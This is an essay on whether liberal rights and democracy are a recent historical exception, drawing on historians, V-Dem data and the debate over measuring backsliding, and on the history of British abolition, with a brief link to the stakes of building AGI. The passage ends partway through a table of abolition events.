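# Whether liberal rights are a historical exception, and what follows for building powerful technology

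## What liberal rights are and when they appeared

Liberal rights are legally protected freedoms that individuals hold against the state and other people. Common examples are freedom of speech and religion, personal liberty, and the rights to property and a fair trial. For most of recorded history, most people had few of these freedoms, and some writers conclude that the societies which now protect them are a historical exception. On that view, the rights depend on particular conditions, and a technology that changed those conditions could end them. Ben Garfinkel (2021) made a similar argument about democracy in *Is democracy a fad?*. He argued that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread, but automation could make people's labour less valuable and so give elites less reason to accept it.

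The strength of such an argument depends on what liberal rights are, how old they are and why they appeared. Historians agree on much of the chronology but disagree sharply about the causes.

### Rights and elections

Liberal rights limit what a government may do to a person, however that government came to power. They are distinct from democracy, which concerns who governs. A liberal democracy has free elections, broad suffrage, checks on the executive and protected liberal rights. An autocracy is a state whose rulers did not gain power through free elections and face few effective checks.

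After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Britain had a version of liberal rights without democracy. Sheri Berman's *The Pipe Dream of Undemocratic Liberalism* (2017) describes a constitution that limited the king, strengthened Parliament and set out important civil rights, alongside an oligarchy that lasted into the early twentieth century. Landowners held almost all cabinet posts, dominated the courts and the civil service, and sent hand-picked members to the House of Commons from depopulated districts. France was the opposite case. The First Republic, proclaimed in 1792, promised all men the vote, along with civil rights, but during the Terror of 1793–94 its government put to death between 20,000 and 40,000 people for supposed counter-revolutionary acts.

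Britain is an imperfect example, because English Catholics suffered legal oppression, the Irish fared worse, and workers lacked full rights to organise and protest. People without political power also tended to have fewer rights, and Berman concludes that liberalism and democracy grew together as excluded groups pressed for both. Many states still have one without the other. In 2017 she cited a count of 97 democracies and only 52 liberal ones by Varieties of Democracy, which scores political systems.

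### The argument about technology

The argument that links this history to technology has four steps:

1. Liberal rights are recent and rare.
2. They arose from chance or from special conditions.
3. Powerful technology could remove those conditions, or fix in place whatever order exists when it arrives. The main candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do.
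4. It therefore matters when, where and under whom people build that technology.

"Chance or special conditions" combines two different explanations. If liberal rights arose by chance, the same circumstances could easily have led to something else. If special conditions produced them, rights were likely to appear wherever those conditions held, and may not last without them. Only someone who accepts the second explanation has something definite to watch, such as the value of ordinary people's labour.

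The conclusion does not depend on every premise. Even if liberal rights were ancient and common, it would still matter who built a technology that could make a political order nearly permanent.

The historical premises depend on four words that writers easily confuse. Something is recent if it began a short time ago relative to the roughly five thousand years that states have existed. It is rare if few of the societies in question have had it. It is contingent if it could easily have turned out differently under similar conditions. It is fragile if ordinary pressures or a change of circumstances would probably destroy it.

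Women's right to vote shows that none of these properties guarantees the next. The right is recent. The historian Lynn Hunt notes in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that women could not vote in national elections anywhere before the end of the nineteenth century. It is rare over the whole of recorded history but common today, when nearly every country that holds elections lets women vote. Its rarity in the past does not make it an accident. Dozens of countries with very different histories adopted it within a few decades of one another, as one would expect if they had a common cause. The order in which they adopted it looks more contingent. The historian Peter Frankopan points out in an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Liberty at risk as threats to freedom grow*, that women in what are now Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan got the vote before women in Britain. Even so, the right has not proved fragile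 where democracy has survived, since no established democracy has taken it back.

### Three centuries of declarations

For Hunt, human rights must be natural (held simply by being human), equal and universal. On her reading, the English Bill of Rights of 1689 met none of these tests. It appealed to the "ancient rights and liberties" of English law, which belonged to the English. As an example of how narrow such a right could be, *Lynn Hunt*, a History News Network review of her book, cites the Bill's provision allowing Protestants to carry arms for their defence.

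By 1776 declarations of rights had begun to refer to all men, whereas earlier English ones had referred to the English. Thomas Jefferson and his colleagues in the American Congress declared that all men were created equal and had unalienable rights, though their Declaration of Independence had no constitutional force and a federal Bill of Rights followed only in 1791. In August 1789, after six days of tumultuous debate, the exhausted French deputies stopped with seventeen of the twenty-four draft articles approved and adopted those as the Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen. The articles referred to "men" and "every man" and did not mention the king, the nobility or the church.

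Even in the twentieth century, rights that were declared universal did not apply to everyone in practice. In 1948 the United Nations opened its Universal Declaration of Human Rights with the claim that all human beings are born free and equal. But *Universal Human Rights* (2013) points out that the Declaration ignored colonialism, which denied most human rights to most Africans and many Asians.

| Date | What changed | Who was still left out | Source |
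|---|---|---|---|
| 1689 | English Bill of Rights | Catholics; the poor, from political life | Berman |
| 1776–1791 | American Declaration of Independence, then the Bill of Rights | Slaves, Native Americans, women | Berman |
| 1789 | French Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen | Women and slaves; at first also Jews and men without property | Hunt |
| 1791–1794 | Equal rights in France for Jews, then for free black men; votes for poor men; an end to colonial slavery | Women; after 1802, people whom Napoleon's forces re-enslaved | Hunt |
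| 1833–1865 | Abolition of slavery by Britain (1833), France (1848, finally) and the United States (1865) | Women, from the vote; black Americans, in practice, for another century | Hunt; Berman |
| Late 19th century onward | First votes for women in national elections | Women in many countries, for decades more | Hunt |
| 1948 | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Peoples under colonial rule | *Universal Human Rights* |

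The age of liberal rights thus depends on whose rights one counts. Propertied English Protestants have held some of them for more than three centuries. Most other people have held them for far less time, and Frankopan notes that universal suffrage is less than a century old in most liberal democracies. Suffrage is strictly a democratic right rather than a liberal one, but it is a fair indication of whom the law treated as a full member of society.

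Some early gains were also reversed. Napoleon restored slavery, which lasted in the remaining French colonies until 1848. French wives won the right to divorce on the same grounds as their husbands in 1792, but the restored monarchy abolished divorce in 1816. Divorce became legal again in 1884, with more restrictions than in 1792. These reversals are evidence that the rights were fragile in their first decades, but they don't show that the rights are fragile now.

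### How far the Enlightenment explains the change

Historians argue over when rights began partly because people tend to accept a practice they believe is very old. AUSPUBLAW's *The Human Rights ‘History Wars’* (2015) explains that it can be unsettling to learn that someone invented such a practice recently.

Hunt dates the invention of these rights to the eighteenth century. She asks how Jefferson could call equal rights self-evident when he owned slaves and people had asserted such equality only at particular times and places. She argues that a growing public learned to feel this equality. Rights require people to see one another as separate individuals capable of moral judgement, and to imagine that strangers have feelings like their own. Neither habit came easily, and Hunt repeats a story about a Madame Duchatelet, who undressed in front of her servants because she did not think it proven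 that valets were men.

On this account, people learned much of this from novels written as letters. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) drew readers into the inner lives of a servant and a middle-class young woman. *Julie* went through 115 French editions by 1800, and one reader told Rousseau that its heroine's death had left him "howling like an animal". Rousseau used the phrase "rights of man" in *The Social Contract* in 1762, and by 1763 it was common in French. Opinion turned against judicial torture in the same period. Montesquieu attacked the practice in 1748, Voltaire and the Italian Cesare Beccaria joined the campaign, and by the 1780s abolition was part of the new doctrine of rights. This timing is most of the evidence for the novels' influence, and Hunt concedes that there is no easy way to prove or even measure how such reading affected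 people's ideas about rights.

Samuel Moyn, a historian of law and ideas, reviewed the book for The Nation and found the connection between sympathy and rights "very loose". Humanitarian feeling need not lead anyone to demand a legal guarantee. It also does little to explain freedom of worship, freedom to publish or the protection of private property, which have separate origins in Stoic philosophy, Christian natural law and seventeenth-century theories of the social contract. Pity could even justify killing, as when petitioners from the Paris Commune urged the National Convention to be inhuman out of love for humanity. The objection about worship, speech and property is serious, because those freedoms make up much of any list of liberal rights. Hunt's account is strongest on personal liberty and the safety of the body. The historian David Bell, in the London Review of Books, thought Moyn's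 criticism partly misplaced, because Hunt was asking why rights came to seem obvious.

Moyn's own chronology begins almost two centuries later. Moyn (2010), in *The Last Utopia: Human Rights in History*, argued that human rights as people now understand them, individual claims that stand above every state, date from the 1970s. Earlier declarations had made rights part of the authority of the nation. He called the 1948 Declaration a "funeral wreath" for wartime hopes, since governments turned at once to the Cold War and anticolonial movements wanted national liberation more than individual protection. In 1968, when the United Nations held an anniversary conference in Tehran under the shah, hardly anyone had heard of Amnesty International. In 1977 Amnesty won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the *New York Times* printed the words "human rights" nearly five times as often as in any earlier year. Moyn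 argued that individual rights became an ideal because people were disillusioned with the earlier ideals of revolutionary socialism and anticolonial nationalism.

Other scholars have proposed both later and earlier dates. Hoffmann (2016), in *Human Rights and History*, prefers the 1990s, because in the 1970s and 1980s the phrase "human rights" still competed with the vocabulary of socialism and anticolonialism. Moyn (2016) replied that there is strong continuity between the 1970s and the 1990s. Martinez (2013) looks much further back, to the use of international law against the transatlantic slave trade.

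These dates mark the beginnings of different things. Moyn accepts that rights existed long before the 1970s as part of the state, and liberal rights are legal protections within a state. His date applies to an international movement and its ideals, and even there Lacroix (2010), in *From the Rights of Man to Human Rights?*, suspected that he had separated old from new too sharply. Hunt's period remains the better guide to when liberal rights appeared.

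In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) challenged the assumption that freedom is a Western inheritance. He proposed looking for the components of the modern idea separately. One is the belief that freedom matters for those who count in a society, and another is the belief that everyone counts. Aristotle held the first belief but excluded women and slaves. Kautilya, an Indian minister of the fourth century BC, prescribed penalties for taking upper-class people into bondage but accepted the slavery of those already enslaved. A century later, the emperor Ashoka went further. In inscriptions across India, he asked people to respect every sect, and he extended this tolerance to the tribes of the forest. In 1591–92, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar ordered that "no man should be interfered with on account of religion".

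Sen's examples show that the components of liberal rights are old and widespread, but not that the complete set is. Sen himself says that nobody in Europe or Asia championed political freedom in the modern sense before the Enlightenment. *Universal Human Rights* likewise finds that human rights were alien to premodern societies, Western and non-Western. A ruler's tolerance also differs from a legal right. When Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb abandoned Akbar's policy of tolerance and violated many of what Sen calls the basic human rights of Hindus, his subjects had no law to stop him.

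Hunt and Moyn disagree more deeply about contingency. Hunt thinks that rights have an inner logic, so that once people have declared them in general terms, each exclusion becomes harder to defend. Her best evidence concerns the French Jews. Of the thousands of grievance lists that French communities drew up in spring 1789, eight asked for equal rights for Jews. That December the National Assembly gave Protestants political equality but postponed a decision on the Jews. A month later it voted 374 to 224 to recognise the rights of the Jews of the south, who could show that they already took part in local politics, and in September 1791 it extended equality to all Jews. Moyn objects that historians too often write as though rights advanced by themselves, when events could have gone many other ways. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had to fight for their freedom. Hunt agrees that revolt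 and war left the deputies in Paris little choice if they wanted to keep the colony, but adds that they would not have conceived of general abolition without the Declaration.

Britain offers a rough comparison. It made no universal declaration of rights in these years, and it admitted Catholics to Parliament in 1829 and Jews in 1858, sixty-seven years after the French vote. Britain reached the same result more slowly, which suggests that the timing depended more on circumstance than the outcome did. But the two cases are hardly independent, because the countries were neighbours and watched each other closely.

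## The case that liberal democracy is a brief exception

States had existed for about five thousand years when France declared the rights of man in 1789. Hardly any had let most of their people choose the government, and few had laws that protected ordinary people from it. Democracy became common only during the next two centuries. Those who see liberal democracy as a brief exception conclude that a forecast of the distant future should start from the whole history of states and treat the last two hundred years as a departure that may not last.

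The argument is that liberal democracy is recent and rare, and will therefore prove fragile. The evidence for the historical claim is much stronger than the evidence for the forecast.

### Unfreedom before 1700

Historians have more numbers on slavery and serfdom than on any other form of unfreedom, yet nobody knows what share of the world's people lived under them. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that share in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017). He planned to collect every scholarly estimate for each region and period, fill the gaps with guesses based on the most similar places, and show the result to historians of slavery. He ran out of time, and he also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between slavery and other kinds of bondage.

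The fragmentary evidence Muehlhauser collected is mixed. According to one history he quotes, slaves made up about 10% of the English population before the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Normans freed slaves on the estates they took over and made them serfs, peasants tied to a lord's land, partly to save the trouble of supervising them. By about 1200 serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery in France, and slavery had become rare in Japan. But slavery flourished in the Islamic world over the same centuries and may have grown there, so the worldwide share of people in slavery may hardly have fallen. Much also depends on whether one counts serfs as slaves. Russia bound its peasants to the land by law as late as 1649, and Muehlhauser thought many forms of serfdom differed little from slavery in terms of political freedom.

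Numbers for other freedoms are even scarcer, and Muehlhauser found that estimates for most human rights cover only the last few decades. Laws are a better guide, at least for Europe. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each German prince chose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could at best move away. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. English law required a licence before publication for most of the seventeenth century, until Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695. When an English woman married, her money and movable goods became her husband's, and she could not make a contract in her own name.

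These examples support the exception view because they come from countries that later led the way in liberal rights. They aren't a survey of the world, and practice elsewhere varied with the ruler, as Akbar's order on religious freedom shows.

Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Life expectancy, income per person, the share of people outside extreme poverty, energy use and military capacity all stay nearly flat until about 1800 and then climb steeply. Income per person, for example, stayed between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, and reached $6,539 in 2000. The sixth measure, political freedom, which he tracked as the share of people living in a democracy, follows the same pattern.

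The early part of that last curve is an assumption. Muehlhauser took his list of democracies from Polity IV, a dataset of government ratings from 1800 onwards. By its ratings, 0.69% of people lived in a democracy in 1800, and he entered 0% for every earlier year. He admitted this was somewhat inaccurate but was confident a real count would look much the same. He is probably right, since Polity uses a modern standard that no large premodern state would meet. But a measure that gives every early society a zero cannot show whether people became more or less free between, say, 500 BC and AD 1500. He also thought the share of people not in slavery might be the best measure of political freedom, but he could not chart it.

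Muehlhauser's colleague Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, found the early evidence just as thin. Most data on quality of life go back no further than 1700, and the earliest systematic records begin around 1300 in a few European countries. He calls the thousands of years between the spread of farming and 1300 the "mystery period", and he found no clear trend across it in slavery, discrimination or the position of women. Historians can therefore be confident that modern liberal democracy was missing for nearly five thousand years, but not that ordinary people were equally unfree throughout.

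### A forecast from five thousand years

Garfinkel based a forecast on this history. He argued that dictatorship was the standard form of government for most of the time that states have existed. The first known state, Uruk in Mesopotamia, was probably a theocracy under a small class of priests. By far the most common artefact from the site is a small bowl, which many archaeologists suspect officials used to ration grain to forced labourers. Monarchy emerged a little later and lasted for thousands of years. Small states with democratic features, such as assemblies that shared power with a ruler, appeared from time to time but tended to lose those features as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. In his view, no sensible person living a thousand years ago would have predicted the modern surge in democracy.

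Two centuries of growth did not reassure him, because other trends of that length have reversed. Some Greek city-states came close to full democracy for a couple of hundred years before it died out. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe from early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth. He also gave examples of longer-lasting trends. Christianity and Islam have endured for well over a thousand years. Egyptians practised mummification for about three thousand years before nearly all of them became Christian, and the rise of states shows no sign of reversing.

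Garfinkel estimated about a 4 in 5 chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years than today. The forecast assumes that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered the figure to 65%, partly because of readers' comments, and described it as mostly made up.

Neither number follows from rarity alone, because the forecast also depends on why democracy spread. If it spread mostly as a cultural wave, Garfinkel expected the wave to peak eventually and societies to drift back to what had been normal. If economic change drove it, the agrarian past is a poor guide to the future. He feared that automation would undo the changes that had helped democracy, but he was willing to suppose that future economic change was, at best, as likely to help democracy as to harm it.

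The 80% estimate depends heavily on the cultural explanation. Suppose that decline is certain if the cultural explanation is right and has a 50% chance if the economic one is right. An overall estimate of 80% then requires 60% confidence in the cultural explanation, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The revised figure of 65% requires only 30% confidence. Someone who thinks that industrial conditions produced democracy, and who is unsure what comes after them, should give an estimate closer to 50% than to 80%.

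### The choice of comparison

A simple rule gives a trend's chance of survival from its age alone. Suppose a trend has lasted T years and someone observes it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the trend to last at least t more years, its whole life must be at least T + t years, so the fraction that has passed must be at most T/(T + t). The chance of that is T/(T + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of reasoning in 1993.

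Garfinkel did not use the rule, but it gives a result close to his original estimate. A trend that is 200 years old has a chance of 200/1,200, or 17%, of lasting another thousand years. That leaves an 83% chance that it will end sooner. The trouble is that nobody can say exactly when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting another 100 years | Chance of lasting another 1,000 years |
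|---|---|---|---|
| Glorious Revolution in Britain, 1688 | 338 years | 77% | 25% |
| Spread of elected government, early 19th century | about 200 years | 67% | 17% |
| Portugal's revolution, which began the latest wave of new democracies, 1974 | 52 years | 34% | 5% |

Each of these dates is defensible, but democracy's estimated chance of surviving the millennium varies fivefold depending on which one is used. Even the highest estimate is low, which supports the exception view. But the rule works only for an observer who knows nothing about a trend except its age, and people know much more than that about democracy. The rule also treats the end of a trend as final, whereas democracy could collapse and return several times in a thousand years, as it did in much of Europe within the twentieth century.

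Readers of Garfinkel's post raised a broader version of the difficulty. One distinguished the share of past societies that were democracies, which plainly counts against democracy's survival, from the share of two-century trends that went on to last much longer, which might not. Garfinkel had offered only a handful of examples for the second comparison. Such trends could "often" reverse even at a reversal rate of 5%, if the list of trends is long enough. The reader proposed compiling a dataset of social trends to work out how many survived.

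Garfinkel liked the idea of a dataset of historical trends. He suggested choosing a few well-documented times and places and recording every trend that historians thought worth mentioning. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which died out. He warned that accounts of older periods may leave out short-lived trends, which would make trends in general look more durable than they were. Without such a dataset, the claim that two-century trends usually reverse remains an impression.

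He had already considered that two centuries of survival might count for more in modern times than in antiquity, because economies and technologies now change so fast. But if change continues at the same speed or faster in the coming centuries, existing trends may also end sooner. He guessed that the two considerations roughly cancel out.

Another reader objected to starting the comparison with states. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, people before about twelve thousand years ago lived in small bands without rulers and made decisions together. If those bands count, autocracy is the exception. In his survey, Karnofsky similarly guessed that between half and all of humanity lived in mobile, fairly equal groups before farming, took 75% as a working figure, and concluded that freedom probably shrank when farming spread. Other researchers think that many early foragers lived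 in settled and unequal communities, some of which kept slaves. Foragers also had no state, so they had no legal rights against one. Their example suggests that people can live without autocrats, but it is weak evidence about the prospects of liberal democracy.

The comparison can just as easily be narrowed to industrialised states, where democracy is common, or to the richer democracies, where it has been durable. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. It credits economic and institutional defences, and argues that bitter partisanship and power-hungry executives are unlikely to create new autocracies unless material conditions allow it. If that is correct, established democracies can withstand ordinary pressures, but they might become fragile if their economic foundations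 changed.

So the choice of comparison depends on why past states were autocratic. If agrarian states were autocratic because they were agrarian, their five thousand years of history are weak evidence about the future of an industrial democracy, but they are much stronger evidence if rulers impose autocracy whenever they can. One reader argued that a well-established democracy reinforces itself, because people's identities, the army's role and the distribution of power adjust to it. Garfinkel accepted that this might matter, but doubted that habit could sustain democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had gone.

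### The record since 1789

A decade or two of recent history can reveal little about the next thousand years, and Garfinkel warned against reading much into it. Writers have often generalised from the mood of their time. In 1984, five years before the Berlin Wall fell, the French writer Jean-François Revel feared that democracy might prove to be "a historical accident, a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". Garfinkel expected democracy to keep spreading in the short run, and gave about a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021. Still, modern history is the only evidence of how modern democracies behave under strain, so it bears more directly on their fragility than ancient history does.

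Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) uses V-Dem's scores, which go back to 1789, to trace the long rise of democracy and its interruptions. There were almost no democracies in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the 1930s, more than half of existing democracies broke down. In the 1960s and 1970s, as many as twenty countries at a time were becoming less democratic. Both declines reversed, and the number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a record 95 in 2016.

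It has since fallen again. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025:

| Type of government | Main features | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free elections, effective checks on the executive, protected civil liberties | 31 | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | Free elections, but weaker checks or liberties | 56 | 19% |
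| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free and fair | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections | 35 | 28% |

The share of people living in autocracies has risen from 50% in 2005 to 74% now, while the share living in liberal democracies has fallen from 17% to 7%. The second share is the better measure for liberal rights, and by that measure liberal democracy is rare even today.

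Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a "grey zone" close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Depending on how one classifies them, there could be between 74 and 95 democracies, so autocracies may not be in the majority.

The most striking change is in the United States, which V-Dem now classifies as an electoral democracy after more than fifty years as a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues put American democracy back at its 1965 level. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest point in over a century, and the scores for civil rights and freedom of expression were at their lowest in sixty years. The scores for elections remained stable. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, reports that several other ratings also fell in 2025. Americans make up about 4% of the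 world's population, so this reclassification accounts for roughly four of the ten percentage points by which the share of people living in liberal democracies has fallen since 2005.

Liberal democracy has declined more worldwide when countries are weighted by population than when they count equally. Nord and colleagues use an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1. If every country counts equally, the average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level.

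The two averages differ because large countries have declined more than small ones. If the score of a country with 100 million people falls by 0.2 and the score of a country with one million rises by 0.2, the average of the two scores stays the same, but the population-weighted average falls by almost 0.2. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people and, in their view, what matters is how many people enjoy it. That is reasonable for describing how humanity lives. The country average is more useful for estimating how likely a state is to become or remain a democracy, because it counts each state as one case.

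Population weighting also makes the totals depend heavily on how a few very large countries are classified. V-Dem now classifies India as an electoral autocracy, but Our World in Data notes that another dataset, the Lexical Index, still counts it as a democracy. Counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would raise the share of humanity living in democracies from 26% to about 43%. The main ratings agree that India has become less democratic but differ on whether it is still a democracy.

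### Whether the recent decline is real

Most of V-Dem's scores depend on country experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether a decline in democracy would still appear in measures that require less judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election. Over the long run, election results fit the usual account of democracy's rise. Incumbents virtually never lost in the early nineteenth century but lost about a third of the time in the 2000s.

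For recent years, however, the two political scientists found little sign of a decline. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, but these attempts did not become more common over time. Governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000, while the number murdered for their work had fallen since about 2008.

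Little and Meng also combined their indicators into a single index. With every country counted equally, the index was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been. Weighted by population, it began falling around 2018, but most of that fall disappeared when they left out India and China.

Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap between their results and the experts' scores. Experts may have become stricter, perhaps because journalists now write so much about threats to democracy. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that simple indicators miss. Little and Meng thought that bias among the experts explained at least part of the gap, and that the burden of proof lay with those raising the alarm. They accepted that democracy had declined in particular countries, including Hungary and Venezuela.

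In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for V-Dem that elected leaders who want more power now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually, and rely less on stuffing ballot boxes. Election results are a poor measure of such changes. Among the more democratic countries, the correlation between V-Dem's electoral index and Little and Meng's index is only 0.16, so the two can hardly be measuring the same thing. Knutsen and colleagues added that supposedly objective indicators also involve hidden judgements.

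Knutsen and colleagues also described V-Dem's protections against bias. V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, for instance about violence during an election, and never simply how democratic a country is. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are unusually harsh and gives less weight to those whose answers diverge from their colleagues'. But Knutsen and colleagues conceded that the model probably could not correct for the bias that Little and Meng suspect, in which all of a country's experts become stricter at the same time.

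Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) have since tested part of the suspicion in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who took part in the 2024 round. Of the 334, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked a random half about the global trend first and their own country second, and asked the other half in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects judgements about single countries, the experts asked about the world first should have been more pessimistic about their own country.

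On a scale from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement, experts who answered the global question first gave their country an average of 0.31. The others gave 0.35, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and experts who had just thought about world democracy were more pessimistic about them by 0.08. The scores that the same experts had earlier given V-Dem followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

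These results make it less likely that a passing mood distorts the scores. They are weaker evidence against a slow change in standards, because years of bad news would have affected both halves of the group alike. V-Dem's own researchers ran the study, though they registered most of their analyses in advance and consulted Little and Meng on the design. Little and Meng later wrote, in a reply to their critics titled *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not settle how democracy had changed.

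Much of the dispute concerns elections, which can be measured with simple facts. Little and Meng acknowledge that most of their indicators leave out civil liberties, and their data end by 2021. Their data therefore could not have shown the American decline of 2025, in which elections held steady while civil liberties and the checks on the president weakened. Liberal rights have no comparable set of objective measures, and expert judgement is still the main evidence that they have recently declined.

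## The case that liberal rights were won by chance and effort, with abolition as the test

Forecasts based on democracy's age and rarity leave out how people won their rights. If people won liberal rights through an unlikely series of events, a society with modern technology could easily have lacked them. Historians have examined this possibility most thoroughly for the abolition of slavery, which gave millions of people the most basic liberal right, personal liberty. Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024) notes that some popular accounts treat abolition as the inevitable march of progress and others as a historical aberration.

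The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. He thinks that if a few decades had gone differently, widespread legal slavery might still exist. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that one might put the chance that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery at 50%, or even lower.

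### A single wave of abolition

MacAskill asks whether abolition is more like electricity or neckties. Once people understood electricity, its usefulness made its spread more or less inevitable. Neckties also spread almost everywhere, but people could easily have settled on wearing something else. Both are now nearly universal, so the worldwide ban on slavery does not show which one abolition resembles.

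Abolition spread in one connected wave, so we can't test how likely it was by counting how many separately developed societies abolished slavery. The French writers Montesquieu and Condorcet denounced slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting the British campaigner Thomas Clarkson. After 1815 Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to make other states give up the slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. If he is right, the dozens of national abolitions count as little more than one independent case.

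Outside this wave, the record shows no steady movement towards freedom. Several Chinese rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it kept returning under new dynasties, and China abolished it for good only in 1909. After the Black Death, serfdom gave way to free labour in western Europe, but lords in parts of eastern Europe tightened it. Even industrial states returned to forced labour. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, who made up about a quarter of its workforce at the peak.

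MacAskill uses these cases to argue that moral progress is not inevitable, and they do support that view. But the Chinese attempts also suggest that people thought of abolition more than once. The British-led wave was unusual in that it lasted.

### How a movement began in Britain

MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of how British antislavery began. Brown starts by observing that people disliked slavery for centuries without organising against it. Roman jurists held that slavery was contrary to nature but that all nations practised it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown compared this attitude with his own towards eating meat, which he finds ethically indefensible but still does. Earlier opponents of slavery had narrower aims than ending it everywhere. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave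 the Native Americans it had conquered, and Islamic reformers in West Africa later tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders.

The Quakers, a Protestant group with no priesthood to silence dissenters, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. Slavery conflicted with their values of peace and simplicity because it depended on violence and produced great wealth. Location also helped those in Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, where slaves were usually 5 to 10% of the population and did much the same work as poor whites. Quakers there could condemn slavery without threatening the whole economy. Quakers who raised the same doubts in Barbados, where sugar planters dominated, made no progress.

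Some Quakers had objected to slavery since the 1680s, but their Society of Friends did not begin to expel members who kept slaves until the 1760s and 1770s, and it did so mainly to reform its own community. When American Quakers asked their wealthy counterparts in London to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the Londoners refused because they did not want to draw attention to themselves.

On Brown's account, the American Revolution turned this private scruple into a public issue. When colonists claimed the rights of Britons, they were told that the British constitution made Parliament sovereign, so they began to claim natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer in Philadelphia, asked why slaves did not have natural rights too. British writers mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

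Neither side intended to free anyone, but both now described slavery as somebody's fault, when people had long accepted it as part of how the world worked. If slaveholding was shameful, opposing it could be a sign of virtue. After Britain lost the war, its elite spent several years asking what had gone wrong with the empire, and people who already had doubts about the slave trade found it easier to raise them. In 1787 a group that included Clarkson and several Quakers founded a society to abolish the trade. Brown considers Clarkson the most important individual, because he was the first to imagine a national public campaign and worked on it until it succeeded. The campaign was also easy to support, because hardly anyone in Britain owned slaves and most people gave up nothing by signing a petition.

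Success in Parliament then depended on events that often had little to do with slavery:

| Event | Effect on the campaign | How it might have gone otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| American independence | Made opposition to slavery a source of national pride in Britain | An undivided empire would have had a larger planter lobby and a government afraid of provoking the colonies |
| French Revolution and the revolt in Saint-Domingue, 1790s | Made reform look dangerous and set abolition back by about a decade | The Commons had voted for gradual abolition in 1792, so the trade might have ended sooner |
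| Death of the prime minister, William Pitt, 1806 | Brought in ministers who had long favoured abolition, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807 | The new ministry lasted only about a year and could easily have fallen first |
| Jamaican rebellion, 1831–32 | Helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies | The violence could have discredited abolition, as it had in the 1790s |
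| Reform Act, 1832 | Produced a Parliament more open to abolitionists, which voted to end slavery in 1833 | The Act had other purposes, and its defeat would have left the slaveholders' allies stronger |

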